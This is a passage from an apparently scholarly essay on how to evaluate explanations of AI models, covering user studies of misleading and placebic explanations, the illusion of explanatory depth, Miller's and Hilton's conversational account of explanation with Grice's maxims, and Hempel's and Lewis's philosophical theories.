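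|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the gap between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if users who see it judge the model differently from users who see how the model works. The first and third explanations were misleading by that definition, even though both matched the model's output in more than 97% of cases.

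This is possible because other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove it with an example in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value, and a model outputs 1 whenever *x*₂ is at least zero. An explanation that attributes the output to *x*₁ will predict every case correctly, although the model never uses *x*₁.

Their measure of fidelity is weaker than the ones that involve changing inputs. An evaluator who altered *x*₂ and left *x*₁ alone would expose the false explanation. However, such an input never occurs in the data, so this test brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this did not prevent the effect. They had more success when they let six other students query the model's behavior for different groups, including by race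 and gender, as only one of the six trusted the model.

### Explanations with no information

The idea of placebic explanations comes from an experiment at a university copying machine. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested whether people respond to requests out of habit, without considering what the other person has said. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if more. The table shows how many people agreed.

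| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favor | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script and comply as long as they hear some reason. When the favor is larger, they pay attention to the reason itself.

Popular accounts often leave out the second row and conclude that any reason works as well as a good one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, objects that the data are too noisy even for the more careful conclusion. For small and big favors combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% agreed when given the empty one, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. The difference for small favors alone is a little more than two standard errors, but each of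 those two groups had only 15 people, and the researchers could have made many other comparisons.

A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. People at copying machines complied less often when the reason given was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

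The original experiment also measured compliance rather than satisfaction, so it is weak evidence about how people judge explanations. It is mainly useful for XAI because researchers can use its empty reason as a control, like a placebo in a medical trial. Comparing an informative explanation with an empty one separates the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

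In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran such a comparison with 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the ages at which fictional people should claim their Social Security pensions. Claiming later means larger monthly payments but fewer years of them, and the best choice also depends on marital status and both spouses' benefits. An online calculator supplied the correct answers.

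Participants practised on ten scenarios, and after each one they saw the best claiming ages and their own errors. One group of 63 received only this feedback. Another 63 also received placebic explanations, and the remaining 63 also received informative ones, which Shymanski and colleagues call "actionable". For a single person who should claim at 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative one was that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without explanations, for bonus pay.

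In this test, the average error per choice was 2.52 years for the group with informative explanations, 2.87 for the group with none and 3.05 for the group with placebic ones. The table gives each comparison's *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Comparison | Test error | Bonus pay |
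|---|---|---|
| Informative and placebic | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Informative and none | 0.0733 (not significant) | 0.0362 |
| Placebic and none | 0.4672 (not significant) | 0.8452 (not significant) |

Informative explanations clearly beat placebic ones, but their advantage over no explanation was significant only when measured by participants' bonuses. Participants lost a quarter of the bonus for each year of error, so any error of four years or more lost them all of it. The paper's abstract does not mention that the advantage over no explanation depends on the measure. Placebic explanations were no better than none, and a separate test found the two groups' errors equal to within half a year.

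Shymanski and colleagues report that people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, but this is true of only one of their three measures of satisfaction. That measure was satisfaction with the "agent", the program that gave the explanations, and ratings were equal to within half a point on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.048). Only one of the three statements in this measure was about the agent's explanations; the other two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it.

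In a second rating, participants judged whether the explanations had helped. Informative explanations scored slightly higher, but the study established neither a difference (*p* = 0.091) nor equality (*p* = 0.416). Results for satisfaction with the practice section were also inconclusive, with no significant difference between any two groups, including the group that received no explanations.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can enjoy using a system whose explanations are empty, but weaker evidence that they cannot tell when an explanation is empty, because the question closest to this had no clear answer. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the help they had received and to the practice section, but they had seen their errors and bonuses before they answered the survey, so they may partly have been rating their own results.

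Other studies with placebic explanations have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues found a similar mismatch with chess puzzles in their earlier experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations increased trust in a recommender system as much as real ones did. But they also cite a study by Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had given them.

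### Feeling that one understands

Even when an explanation contains real information, people can overestimate how much they have learned from it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called a general form of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

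People rated their understanding higher before they had to explain anything than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or film plots.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who receive explanations of a model. In a setting close to the bank's, participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a model of 100 decision trees. As an explanation, each detail about the applicant was shaded in color according to its Shapley value. The study tested 107 people online and another 40 under supervision by video call.

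The online participants rated their understanding of the model at an average of 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only its predictions, and 4.75 after seeing the explanations. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and took an eight-question test. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before the explanations. In the supervised group, it fell from 4.60 after the explanations to 3.73 at the end.

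The test scores suggest that the lower ratings were more realistic. Six questions asked for the model's prediction in a new case, with five possible answers, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The online participants averaged 2.66 and the supervised ones 2.85. Nobody took the test without seeing the explanations, so even this small advantage over guessing might come from common sense about loans.

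It is less certain that the fall in ratings shows the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil found. In the supervised group, writing down how the model worked was enough to lower the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. Online, neither the writing nor the test had a significant effect, and ratings dropped only when people saw their marks. Someone who has just learned that she got three answers out of eight right has a good reason to lower her rating, whatever caused her earlier confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) also found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion. A lower rating may therefore reflect greater caution in general rather than a defect in one particular explanation.

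Still, feature attributions in particular may plausibly encourage overconfidence. Chromik and colleagues point out that Shapley values are simple numbers that hide the interactions between features. In the earlier example with three warning signs, the applicant might reasonably infer from the Shapley values that clearing one missed payment would lower her score, though it would not. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found in a user study that people drew unsupported conclusions from explanations that were faithful to the model, and were overconfident about those conclusions.

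Conversation with a language model may have a similar effect. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference poster, reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests this may be partly because people count information they could easily look up or get from an AI as something they already know.

Understanding can also improve without people noticing. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a study in which showing people the inner workings of a model improved their measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it. Real improvements are hard to achieve. According to the survey, Hase and Bansal tested several explanation methods and found that only LIME helped people predict the model's output, and only on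 tabular data.

### Understanding the model and doing the task

In the pension study, the correct answer was the output of the calculator being explained, so anyone who learned to predict the calculator had learned to do the task. The test therefore measured understanding and usefulness together. Usually they are separate. A loan officer who can predict every decision of the bank's model would get full marks in forward simulation, but to lend to people who will repay, she also has to recognize the model's mistakes.

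An explanation can help her do this even if she learns little about the model in general. Suppose it shows that the model gave great weight to an income of $400 a month, and she sees that someone left out a zero. She can then correct the application without being able to predict the model's next decision.

Task success needs careful measurement too, because an explanation can lead people to accept bad advice as well as good. Schuff and colleagues cite many studies in which people made better decisions when a system explained its outputs, and later work in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong outputs. They also cite a recent meta-analysis by Haag, which found no significant difference between types of explanation in their effect on task performance.

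### The case for self-reports

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to ask people what they think of an explanation. One is that people decide whether to read and use it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* argues that, in practice, people will not use an explanation they dislike, even if it benefits them. For example, in the nutrition experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred the system that helped them less. Given a choice, they might well have stopped using the better one, which researchers who measured only performance would not have predicted.

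The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. The paper cites a finding that people tend to accept AI more when they see it as useful and trustworthy, but this doesn't show whether dissatisfied people stop reading explanations. Schuff and colleagues describe a closer parallel from teaching, a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active classes learned more than students in ordinary lectures but felt that they had learned less. The researchers attributed this to the extra effort, which students mistook for a sign of poor learning. Such a feeling can put students off a method that works, and teachers can correct it only if they know about it.

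Ratings can also reveal practical faults in an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied. A developer who saw satisfaction fall might shorten the explanation before users stopped using it.

How informative a rating is depends on the question asked. In Schuff and colleagues' full analysis of their restaurant-review study, higher ratings of predictability went with somewhat better predictions, but higher ratings of trust went with worse ones. Combining the two questions into one score could hide both results. It may also matter who answers. Shymanski and colleagues mention evidence that ratings from experts in the task are more informative, and nearly all of their own participants were beginners.

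Satisfaction may also be a goal in itself. People sometimes ask why out of curiosity, with no decision or prediction to make. If the answer is true and they are happy with it, it is hard to say what more the explanation should have done. Similarly, Schuff and colleagues cite research on computer interfaces in which users preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower. This preference is reasonable because they cared about more than speed. But curious people still want a true answer, and their satisfaction does not show whether the answer they got is true.

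## The argument that explaining is a social act

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a form of conversation. Miller brought the argument into XAI, where many researchers were identifying the causes of a model's output and treating them as a finished explanation. If the argument is right, even perfect fidelity can't settle how good an explanation is. It has five steps:

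1. Explaining requires an explainer, something to explain and an explainee.
2. The explainee wants to know why one thing happened rather than another, and the foil depends on her.
3. An event has too many causes to state, so the explainer has to select some of them, according to what the explainee doesn't yet know.
4. The exchange is a conversation, so the explainer should follow the rules of cooperative conversation.
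5. Therefore, the quality of an explanation depends partly on who receives it.

### The steps in detail

Hilton supports the first step with a point about grammar. In a passage Miller quotes, Hilton observes that people speak of giving explanations but not of giving perceptions or memories, and that "explain" is a three-place verb, as in "Someone explains something to someone." Hilton also separates diagnosing the causes from conveying them to someone to close a gap in that person's knowledge. Miller concludes that a program that extracts a chain of causes and displays it has done only the diagnosis. The bank's printout of every decision tree would be an example.

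Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, uses the question of why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan to show how much the answer depends on the foil. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is that hundreds of thousands of people would have died in taking one Pacific island after another. If the question is why the US bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. Either using the bomb or fighting a conventional campaign required the US to be at war, so the war does not explain why it chose the bomb. Hilton therefore treats a question and its answer as a single unit.

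The third step is about how explainers select causes. As Miller points out, the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. Hilton and the psychologist Ben Slugoski proposed that explainers look for conditions that are abnormal against the background knowledge they share with the explainee. One of their examples is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Faulty seals seem a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere, although Miller describes the oxygen as a known cause and the seals as only a likely one. The explainer leaves out the oxygen because everyone already knows it is present at every shuttle launch.

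Cheng and Novick (1991) give a rival account of the same choice, arguing that people pick the factor that varies with the effect within a "focal set" of events implied by the context. If the focal set is shuttle launches, oxygen was present at all of them, whether or not the shuttle exploded, but faulty seals were not. People should therefore pick the seals under this account too, but the account doesn't involve what the explainee knows. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need to keep the event the same and change only the explainee's knowledge.

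The rules in the fourth step come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described four kinds of maxim that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Each of them applies to the bank:

- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack sufficient evidence for. A clerk who blames the applicant's income without checking what the model used breaks this rule.
- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more. The printout gives far too much.
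- Relation: be relevant. The applicant's car is irrelevant if she is asking about the colleague whose car is just as old.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. A letter that gives the reason as "feature v07" would break this rule even if it were accurate.

Grice's maxims of quantity and relation imply that an explainer should leave out causes the recipient already knows. The same letter can therefore be informative to one applicant but not to another, which is the main support for the conclusion that explaining is a social act.

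### A spider or a beetle

Miller illustrates the argument with an imaginary program that sorts images of arthropods into types. These are some of the features that distinguish the types:

| | Legs | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A person asks a program why it labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. It could also have mentioned the eyes or the wings, but one difference is enough. If the person had asked why it labelled another image as a fly instead of a beetle, the number of legs would not have explained the label, because both have six. The program would have had to mention the eyes.

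The person then asks why the program inferred that there were eight legs, and the program highlights the legs it counted in the image. When the person asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. Finally, the person objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

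Each of the four answers would be useless as a reply to any of the other questions, although they all concern the same label and are given to the same explainee. The right answer changes because she knows more after each reply and asks about something else, so a program that explains itself this way has to keep track of what it has already told her.

Miller describes the dialogue as idealised. Its first two answers are true only if the program works by counting legs. A trained neural network might have no step that counts anything, and those answers would then be false even if they suited the questions well.

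### Ruling out possibilities

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the idea of filling a gap in someone's knowledge precise. In their model, as Miller summarises it, a situation consists of a set of variables, the rules that connect them, and a value for each variable. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- the event and the outcome both occurred;
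- the outcome would not have occurred if the variables in the event had had certain other values;
- the event includes nothing irrelevant.

An explainee's epistemic state is the set of situations she considers possible. Explaining an outcome to her means giving her facts that rule out some of these situations, until she can identify the cause.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has a missed payment on file or who fails an identity check. The applicant knows this rule and knows that the bank refused her, but she hasn't seen her file. As far as she knows, either her file shows a missed payment and she passed the identity check, or her payments are in order and she failed the check. If the bank tells her about the missed payment, she can rule out the second possibility and knows the cause.

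A new branch manager with the file open would learn nothing from being told about the missed payment, which is already on the screen. But the manager may not know that the bank refuses everyone with a missed payment. Halpern and Pearl allow for this too, since an explanation in their model can describe the rules as well as the values of the variables. So the bank would need to give two different explanations of the same refusal, both true.

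Halpern and Pearl also compare partial explanations by explanatory power, which is how much each would have raised the explainee's estimate of the outcome's probability. For example, a fact that would have raised her estimate of the chance of refusal from 20% to 90% has more explanatory power than one that would have raised it only to 40%.

In this model, the quality of an explanation depends on the explainee, but it isn't a matter of taste. Once someone has written down what the explainee considers possible, anyone can calculate what an explanation rules out without asking her how satisfied she is. The difficulty is finding out what she considers possible, since the bank would have to ask her or guess.

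The model also allows false explanations, so the requirement that an explanation be true has to come from outside it. Miller describes an explanation in this model as a fact that *would* be an actual cause if it were found to be true. If the bank wrongly told the applicant that she had failed the identity check, this would narrow down the possibilities she was considering just as well, but to the wrong one.

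In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard develop a newer formal account that combines a theory of conversation with the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They report that several widely recognised virtues of explanations follow from this account and don't need to be added as separate criteria.

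### The experiments

In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski and colleagues tested whether explainers take account of what the explainee knows. As Miller describes the study, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. The report covered both George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then had to explain to another person why George had done it. This person, actually one of the researchers, supposedly knew about George, the circumstances, or neither.

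Participants gave different explanations to different listeners. They tended to choose a single abnormal cause that they thought the listener didn't know about. A second experiment confirmed that speakers adapt their explanations of the same event to what the person asking knows.

Covariation alone does not easily explain this result, because the facts about the fight were the same for every hearer. Its defenders could reply that the hearer's knowledge changes the focal set, but then their account would also depend on the hearer.

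Another result, from the second experiment, fits the social account less well. People high in self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behavior to the social situation, adapted their explanations no more than others did, and possibly less. The experiments also tested what speakers choose to say, not whether hearers learn more from explanations adapted to them, and the hearer in this case was a researcher playing a part.

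Vasilyeva and colleagues, whom Miller also cites, studied explainees. Some participants had to work out what caused certain organisms to have a trait, others had to sort the organisms into groups, and others had to say what the trait was for. Participants then rated different types of explanation and preferred the type that suited their task. This is more direct evidence that judgements of quality vary with the explainee's purpose, though it is limited to ratings.

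#### Irrelevant details

The psychologists Tetlock and Boettger studied how people interpret what others tell them. According to Miller, they told participants that a student called David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his average grade. Some participants also received irrelevant details about David. These details made predictions less extreme, which is called the dilution effect. Participants who received them predicted a higher grade when David studied for 3 hours, and a lower one when he studied for 31, than participants who did not.

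The explanation based on Grice is that people expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant, so they try to use every detail, and the details that support no prediction weaken the effect of those that do. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the information was a random selection from David's history. These participants had no reason to assume that the details mattered, and the dilution effect disappeared.

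Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), again found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the rules of conversation applied. But Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data, found weak support at best for the conversational explanation, and argued that the effect has to do with motivation instead. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defended the original conclusion and criticised the alternative.

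The participants in these studies were also predicting grades, not judging explanations. If the effect does carry over to explanations, a bank that pads its refusal letter with minor factors would make the main reason seem less important than it was. That would be another argument for the US commentary's advice against giving applicants more than four reasons, even if every factor in the letter were accurate.

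People also consider who is speaking. In an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, which Miller describes, participants heard about a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. They trusted the bystander more, and later remembered false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, but not those in the driver's. A bank explaining its own refusal is, like the driver, not neutral, so an applicant may reasonably discount what it tells her. The same words from an independent adviser might convince her even if they were wrong.

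#### One cause or two

Lombrozo studied a different kind of selection, the choice between explanations with one cause and explanations with several. In an earlier study, Read and Marcus-Newhall had described a woman, Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. But one pregnancy may well be more probable than three separate problems at once, so people could have preferred that explanation because it was more probable, not because it was simpler.

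Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, invented diseases on a planet called Zorg to separate simplicity from probability. An alien has two symptoms. One disease always causes both, and two other diseases each cause one. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

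In the second experiment, 144 students also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, and 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the probability of having both common diseases is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 0.67, compared with 50/750, or about 0.07, for the rare one. In a third experiment, 108 students saw screens of aliens with their test results and judged for themselves how common each disease was. The table shows the share of participants who preferred the single disease.

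| Probability of one disease compared with two | Students who read the numbers | Students who saw the test results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly less likely (9 to 10) | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 67% | 56% |
| One tenth as likely | 39% | 41% |

People preferred simpler explanations that were less probable, but they also took probability into account, since fewer chose the single disease as it became less likely. Lombrozo calculated that the choices in the second experiment matched what people would choose if they used the numbers properly but began by believing the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other.

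The preference was much weaker when participants did not have to combine the probabilities themselves. In a version where having both diseases was 1.5 times as likely as having the single one, 61% preferred the single disease. This fell to 17% when Lombrozo also stated how many aliens had both diseases. Among students who did not see that number but were asked for the most *likely* explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46% still chose the single disease. Lombrozo suggests that people use simplicity as a guide when they lack clear information about probability, which is different from preferring a simple explanation they know to be improbable.

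The preference for simple explanations also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a later study of 544 adults, found that it was strongest when one or two causes could explain two independent effects, as in the Zorg problem. It was modest when either one cause or two causes acting together could explain a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

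Miller uses Lombrozo's work to show that people do not always consider the most probable explanation the best. However, the students in her Zorg experiments had nobody to explain anything to and were choosing the explanation that satisfied them. The experiments therefore support the claim that people select causes, but provide little evidence about whether they do so for the sake of a listener.

### From how people explain to how they should

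These findings describe what people do when they explain or listen to explanations. They do not establish what the bank ought to do, and some of the habits they describe are bad. In Lombrozo's third experiment, students who chose the single disease when it was half as likely as the two-disease explanation estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the two diseases estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that the choice of explanation probably caused the overestimate, rather than the reverse. An explainer who offers a simple but improbable explanation because people like it may therefore also give them false beliefs about other cases.

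Miller recommends studying how people explain things to each other as a good way to start designing explanations for people. This is reasonable, because explainees will expect an AI system to be relevant and brief, as Grice's maxims require. More boldly, he recommends that simplicity, generality and agreement with what people already believe count "beside or even above likelihood" if the goal is to gain people's trust. This assumes that gaining trust is worthwhile even if the explanation is less likely to be true, which neither Hilton's argument nor the experiments support.

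Miller limits the argument to everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, as opposed to scientific explanations of general relationships. An explanation of why one loan was refused is everyday in this sense. An auditor who asks how the model treats older applicants in general is asking something closer to a scientific question. The points about foils and selection may still apply to her, since she too has gaps in her knowledge, but the experiments about George and the aliens do not test this. The boundary between the two kinds of explanation isn't sharp, since Miller accepts that everyday explanations sometimes refer to general theories.

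Another objection is that people can explain things to themselves. Miller allows for this by letting the same person be both explainer and explainee, but then explaining need not be social in the ordinary sense. The explanation still depends on its recipient, however. A mechanic who works out alone why an engine stalls has a foil in mind and lacks a particular piece of information, so which explanation helps her depends on what she already knows. The argument's conclusion therefore follows from the steps about foils and selection, and the claim that explaining is a conversation adds less than Hilton suggests.

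Miller also cites research by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, which found that trying to explain something can improve a person's understanding even if she never finds the correct explanation. This benefit comes from the activity of explaining, so it doesn't count in favor of the incorrect explanation she ends up with.

### What the rules of conversation require

The social argument supports using user-dependent criteria as well as fidelity, but gives no reason to use them instead of it. Grice's rule of quality is about truth, and Hilton likewise writes that explanations should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. Quantity, relation and manner depend on the explainee, because what is new, relevant or clear to one person may not be to another. Quality does not depend on the explainee in this way, since whether the missed payment led to the refusal is the same whoever reads the letter.

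Grice's rule of quality differs slightly from fidelity. The first half concerns what the speaker believes, so a clerk who sincerely repeats a wrong reason complies with it. The second half is stricter and requires sufficient evidence. When a separate program generates the explanation of a model, that evidence would have to include a test of whether the program describes the model accurately. A bank that never runs such a test can break the rule without deliberately lying.

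Miller calls truth a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good explanation, but defines this condition to cover facts that are true *or* that the explainee considers likely. The letter that wrongly blames the applicant's income could therefore meet the condition if she finds that reason likely. This condition is closer to plausibility than to fidelity, and weaker than what Grice requires.

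In one respect, the rules of conversation require more than fidelity does. People draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention, which Grice called implicature. In Miller's example, someone asked about the food at an event answers that it was certainly healthy, and the listener gathers that it wasn't very good. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "Most of our borrowers earn more than you do." This may be true, but she has asked why it refused her and expects a relevant answer, so she will conclude that her income was the reason. The bank therefore has to check both that the sentence matches its records and that what she will infer from it is true of the model.

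### Explanations that two people build

In Hilton's account, one person has the information and the other lacks it. Rohlfing and colleagues take the stronger view that the explainer and the explainee construct the explanation together. On their view, the explainee's questions and signs of confusion help determine what the explanation contains, as well as showing whether she has understood it.

For example, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) studied how people describe objects by asking one person to help another identify abstract figures made from tangram pieces. Each pair matched the same figures six times. In one conversation, the first speaker said that a figure looked like someone trying to climb stairs. The partner asked whether there was a diamond on the right side, and the speaker said yes, adding that the diamond looked as if it was coming off the back. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark,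 once both people believed that the partner had understood, the description became part of their common ground, the knowledge they could both take for granted.

Describing a figure is easier to do jointly than explaining an event. Two people can agree to call a shape a climber, and nothing makes them wrong. But the applicant and the clerk could agree that her car was the reason for the refusal and still be wrong. They can decide together which question to discuss, how much detail to give and what words to use, but which answers are correct depends on the model.

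A conversation can still help to correct mistakes. Antaki and Leudar, whose research Miller reviews, found that most statements in everyday explanations are meant to back up a claim. If the bank blames a missed payment, the applicant may reply that she paid on time, and the bank then has to show her the record. She may be able to prove the record wrong. Comparing the explanation with the model would not reveal this error, because the explanation is faithful to the model, which has false information.

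Evaluating a joint explanation is harder than evaluating a letter, partly because it isn't obvious when the explanation is finished. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer should end with an examination, in which the explainee answers questions to show that she has understood. Some of the questions should be new, since she could answer the old ones by repeating what she has heard. Forward simulation similarly tests the explainee on new cases. Walton also included a rule for stopping for practical reasons, so that an explainee can't prolong the conversation forever by asking for more explanations.

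Developers tried to build such dialogues long before the current interest in XAI. Gilbert's review of early expert systems, *Explanation and dialogue*, reports that the first ones explained a conclusion by showing users an edited version of the steps in its proof. This helped people debugging the system but was of little use to most others, so developers began to build systems that let users negotiate with them over the topic of the explanation. One of these, Alison Cawsey's EDGE, recorded what the user knew and how expert she was, and updated this record from her answers and requests for clarification. According to Miller, however, the evaluation of EDGE was anecdotal, involved only a few people, and did not compare it with a system without dialogue.

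Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, turn some of these ideas into criteria for current AI systems. They hold that an explanation's quality is relative to the gap between what the explainee understands and what she needs to understand for her purpose. One criterion is interactivity, meaning that the explainee can get answers to follow-up questions. They list it separately from faithfulness, which is sensible because a chatbot could answer every question the applicant asks and be wrong about the model each time.

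There is more evidence that people want contrastive explanations of AI systems than that they benefit from them. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which people often asked "why not" questions about applications that respond to their surroundings. He adds that most developers who have dealt with such questions did not look for the difference between the fact and the foil. If the applicant received one full explanation of her refusal and another of her colleague's approval, for example, she would have to find the difference herself.

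*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations designed around what explainees already believe. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees looked for signs such as details of personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotions. The researchers put these signs into instructions for a language model, which then explained in ordinary sentences why a classifier had labelled a review as genuine or fake. They compared these explanations with a standard method that highlights the words most important to the classifier. The 166 participants rated the sentences as more understandable, satisfying and persuasive, and as more helpful for making decisions.

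The social account would predict this result, but the two kinds of explanation differed in more than one way. People may prefer sentences to highlighted words, and testing this would require a comparison with sentences written without using the interviews. The ratings also don't establish whether the explanations were accurate. The language model was instructed to mention signs that people find meaningful, and Naveed and colleagues point out that classifiers often rely on words that people would not use to judge a review. If the classifier had labelled a review as fake because of a statistical pattern in the review's vocabulary, an explanation that mentioned the lack of personal detail would be relevant, clear and easy to believe, but it would break Grice's first rule.

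## Whether the audience is part of an explanation or only of its telling

Philosophers who study explanation generally agree that a speaker should suit her words to her listener, but they disagree about whether the explanation itself depends on the listener. On one view, the explanation of a car crash exists before anyone asks about it, and the audience affects only which parts a speaker mentions and how she describes them. On the other view, an explanation is an answer to a question, so it doesn't exist until someone asks. Hilton's claim that explaining is a form of conversation fits either view, because it may describe only how explanations are told.

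The dispute affects how we should judge explanations. If the audience is part of only the telling, user-independent criteria measure the explanation and user-dependent ones measure its delivery. If the audience is part of the explanation, nobody can judge an explanation without first specifying which question it answers and for whom.

### Hempel's comparison with a proof

The philosopher Carl Hempel developed the theory that long dominated the subject. Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, describes its main version. In this version, an ideal explanation of an event is an argument whose conclusion is that the event took place. Its premises are laws of nature and particular facts, all of them true and none superfluous, and together they guarantee the conclusion.

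Suppose someone asks why a tower's shadow is 303 feet long. The tower is 175 feet high, the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, and light travels in straight lines. By trigonometry, the shadow's length is 175 / tan 30°, or about 303 feet. This argument meets Hempel's conditions no matter who reads it.

Hempel compared explanations to mathematical proofs. A proof may baffle one student and bore another, but its validity doesn't depend on who reads it. He knew that "explain" can also mean removing a particular person's puzzlement, but he set that sense aside because he wanted to describe the logical structure of explanations, as logicians do for proofs.

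Hempel seems to hold that understanding depends on a person's beliefs and abilities, that the quality of a scientific explanation does not, and that explanation aims at understanding. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) examines whether these three views are consistent. Mathematical proofs suggest that they are, since mathematicians publish proofs to convince one another, yet a proof that convinces nobody can still be valid.

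A more serious problem is that the calculation about the tower also works backwards. One can deduce from the length of the shadow and the position of the sun that the tower is 303 × tan 30°, or 175 feet, high. This argument seems to meet the same conditions, yet hardly anyone would say that the tower is 175 feet high because its shadow is 303 feet long. Philosophers call this the problem of asymmetry.

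Lewis points out that when laws make an event only probable, Hempel's theory also makes the correctness of an explanation depend partly on the current state of knowledge. He objects that ignorance can only make an explanation seem correct.

### Lewis on causal histories

Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash has many causes, including an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, so the complete history is enormous. Lewis is willing to call the whole truth about this history "the whole explanation", but nobody could ever know or tell it.

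One person may say that the cause of a crash was the bald tire, another the driver's drunkenness, and a third the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks they can agree about the whole causal history and disagree only about which part matters most for some purpose, such as assigning blame or preventing another crash. Their purposes do not affect whether the tire was among the causes.

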